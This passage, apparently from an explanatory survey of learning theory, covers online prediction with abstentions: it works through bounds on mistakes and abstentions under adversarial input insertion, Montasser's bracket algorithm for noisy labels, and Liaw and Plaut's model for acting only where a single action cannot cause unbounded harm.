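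| a | Mistakes, at most | Counted abstentions, at most | No learner can guarantee fewer mistakes and fewer abstentions than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 63 | 437,000 | 1 and 15,800 |
| 1/2 | 2,000 | 13,800 | 31 and 500 |
| 3/4 | 63,200 | 437 | 988 and 16 |

For larger VC dimensions, the method in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* was less efficient. It ran one learner for each guess about which past inputs were ordinary, then combined the learners. Keeping abstentions to about T^(1−a) allowed up to order T^(3a) mistakes, so setting a = 1/4 balanced the two at order T^(3/4).

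Blanchard and colleagues closed this gap for adversaries that fix their insertions in advance. Their learner makes at most order T^a mistakes and dT^(1−a) counted abstentions, and no learner can improve on these rates for every class. Their learner looks for groups of past inputs whose labels it could not work out from the rest of the past data. As with the cutoffs, only a limited number of past inputs could have caused an abstention had they arrived last. Ordinary inputs arrive in random order, so the newest one rarely causes an abstention.

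### When the labels follow no rule

Montasser lets the adversary choose the labels as well and counts only the mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class. This alone rules out a constant limit on both the excess mistakes and the abstentions on ordinary inputs. Suppose that every input is ordinary, the labels are fair coin flips, and the class contains only the two constant rules. Over a million rounds, a learner that never abstains makes about 399 more mistakes than the better rule. Each abstention avoids half a mistake on average, so the learner must abstain about 798 times to bring that excess to zero. With a fixed price below one half, the savings from further abstentions would offset the excess, but here every abstention is counted as an error.

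The algorithm pairs rules into what Montasser calls brackets. For cutoffs, a bracket has a lower and an upper cutoff. It abstains on inputs between the two and answers on the rest. Every rule lies inside some bracket, and that bracket never makes more mistakes than the rule, because it either gives the same answer or abstains.

The learner builds its brackets from all past inputs, choosing pairs of rules that agree on every one. The rules in each pair therefore agree on the past ordinary inputs, even though the learner can't identify those. Once there have been enough ordinary inputs, a new one rarely falls where a bracket's two rules disagree. The learner then runs exponential weights with the brackets as experts and rebuilds them after every block of T^(1−a) rounds. With shorter blocks, the learner abstains less while waiting for its first brackets, but it restarts the weights more often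 and so makes more mistakes.

When a = 1/3, a million rounds form 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds each. For cutoffs, the bound then allows about 26,000 more mistakes than the best cutoff makes. It also allows up to 20,000 counted abstentions before the learner has collected 10,000 ordinary inputs, and relatively few afterward.

If one rule is perfect, the same algorithm with a = 1/2 keeps both counts to order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for linear classifiers with any fixed number of features. Edelman and Goel had proved a T^(2/3) bound for two features. Both results hold even if the adversary adapts its insertions to the learner's past actions.

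### When one action can cost any amount

Counting mistakes, separately or together with abstentions, assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers decisions where a single action can do unlimited harm, such as a fatal error by a surgical robot. In each round the learner sees an input and either acts, following a policy it already has, or abstains. The reward is 0 for abstaining and at most 1 for acting, with no lower limit on how bad acting can be. The learner observes a noisy reward only if it acts.

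No learner can succeed here without further assumptions, because it can find out that an action is disastrous only by trying it. Liaw and Plaut assume that inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that similar inputs have similar rewards, with the expected reward for acting changing by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. They also assume that acting has a positive expected reward at one known point, the origin. The origin represents the conditions the policy was built for, and distance from it measures how unfamiliar an input is.

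Two theorems show why the learner must take that distance into account. If the average distance of an input from the origin is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms do this, since they start by trying every action once. If all the inputs lie at distance T, no learner can keep its regret below order T. Acting may gain 1 everywhere or lose LT − 1 everywhere. One attempt would reveal which, but if the answer is bad, that attempt loses about as much as the learner could gain over the whole game.

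The algorithm always abstains on inputs outside a ball of radius log T around the origin. It divides the ball into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show, with high confidence, that acting there has a negative expected reward. After that, it always abstains in that cell.

For a million rounds, the radius is 13.8. If L is 1, an action inside the ball has an expected loss of at most about 14. The learner may still take many harmful actions while it tests the cells, but the assumption about similar inputs limits how harmful each can be.

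For inputs with n numerical features, the regret is of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(log T)^(n+1) + T × (the probability that an input lies outside the ball).

Here the benchmark chooses the better of acting and abstaining for each input. The second term is the reward that the learner may miss by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. For any fixed distribution, both terms grow more slowly than T, but the first can take many rounds to become useful. With one feature and a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and (log T)² is 191. Their product, leaving out constants, is 1.9 million, while a learner that always abstained would have a regret of at most one million. The product falls below T, the limit for always abstaining, only after about 25 million rounds, and with more features it takes longer.

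The algorithm must also know L, the noise level and the length of the game. If L is too low, the ball may contain actions far more harmful than the learner expects. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that the learner in their model can recover from any loss if the game is long enough. A loss of a million is large in a game of a million rounds but negligible over a trillion. Their regret bound therefore doesn't cover a death or any other harm that later rewards cannot offset.
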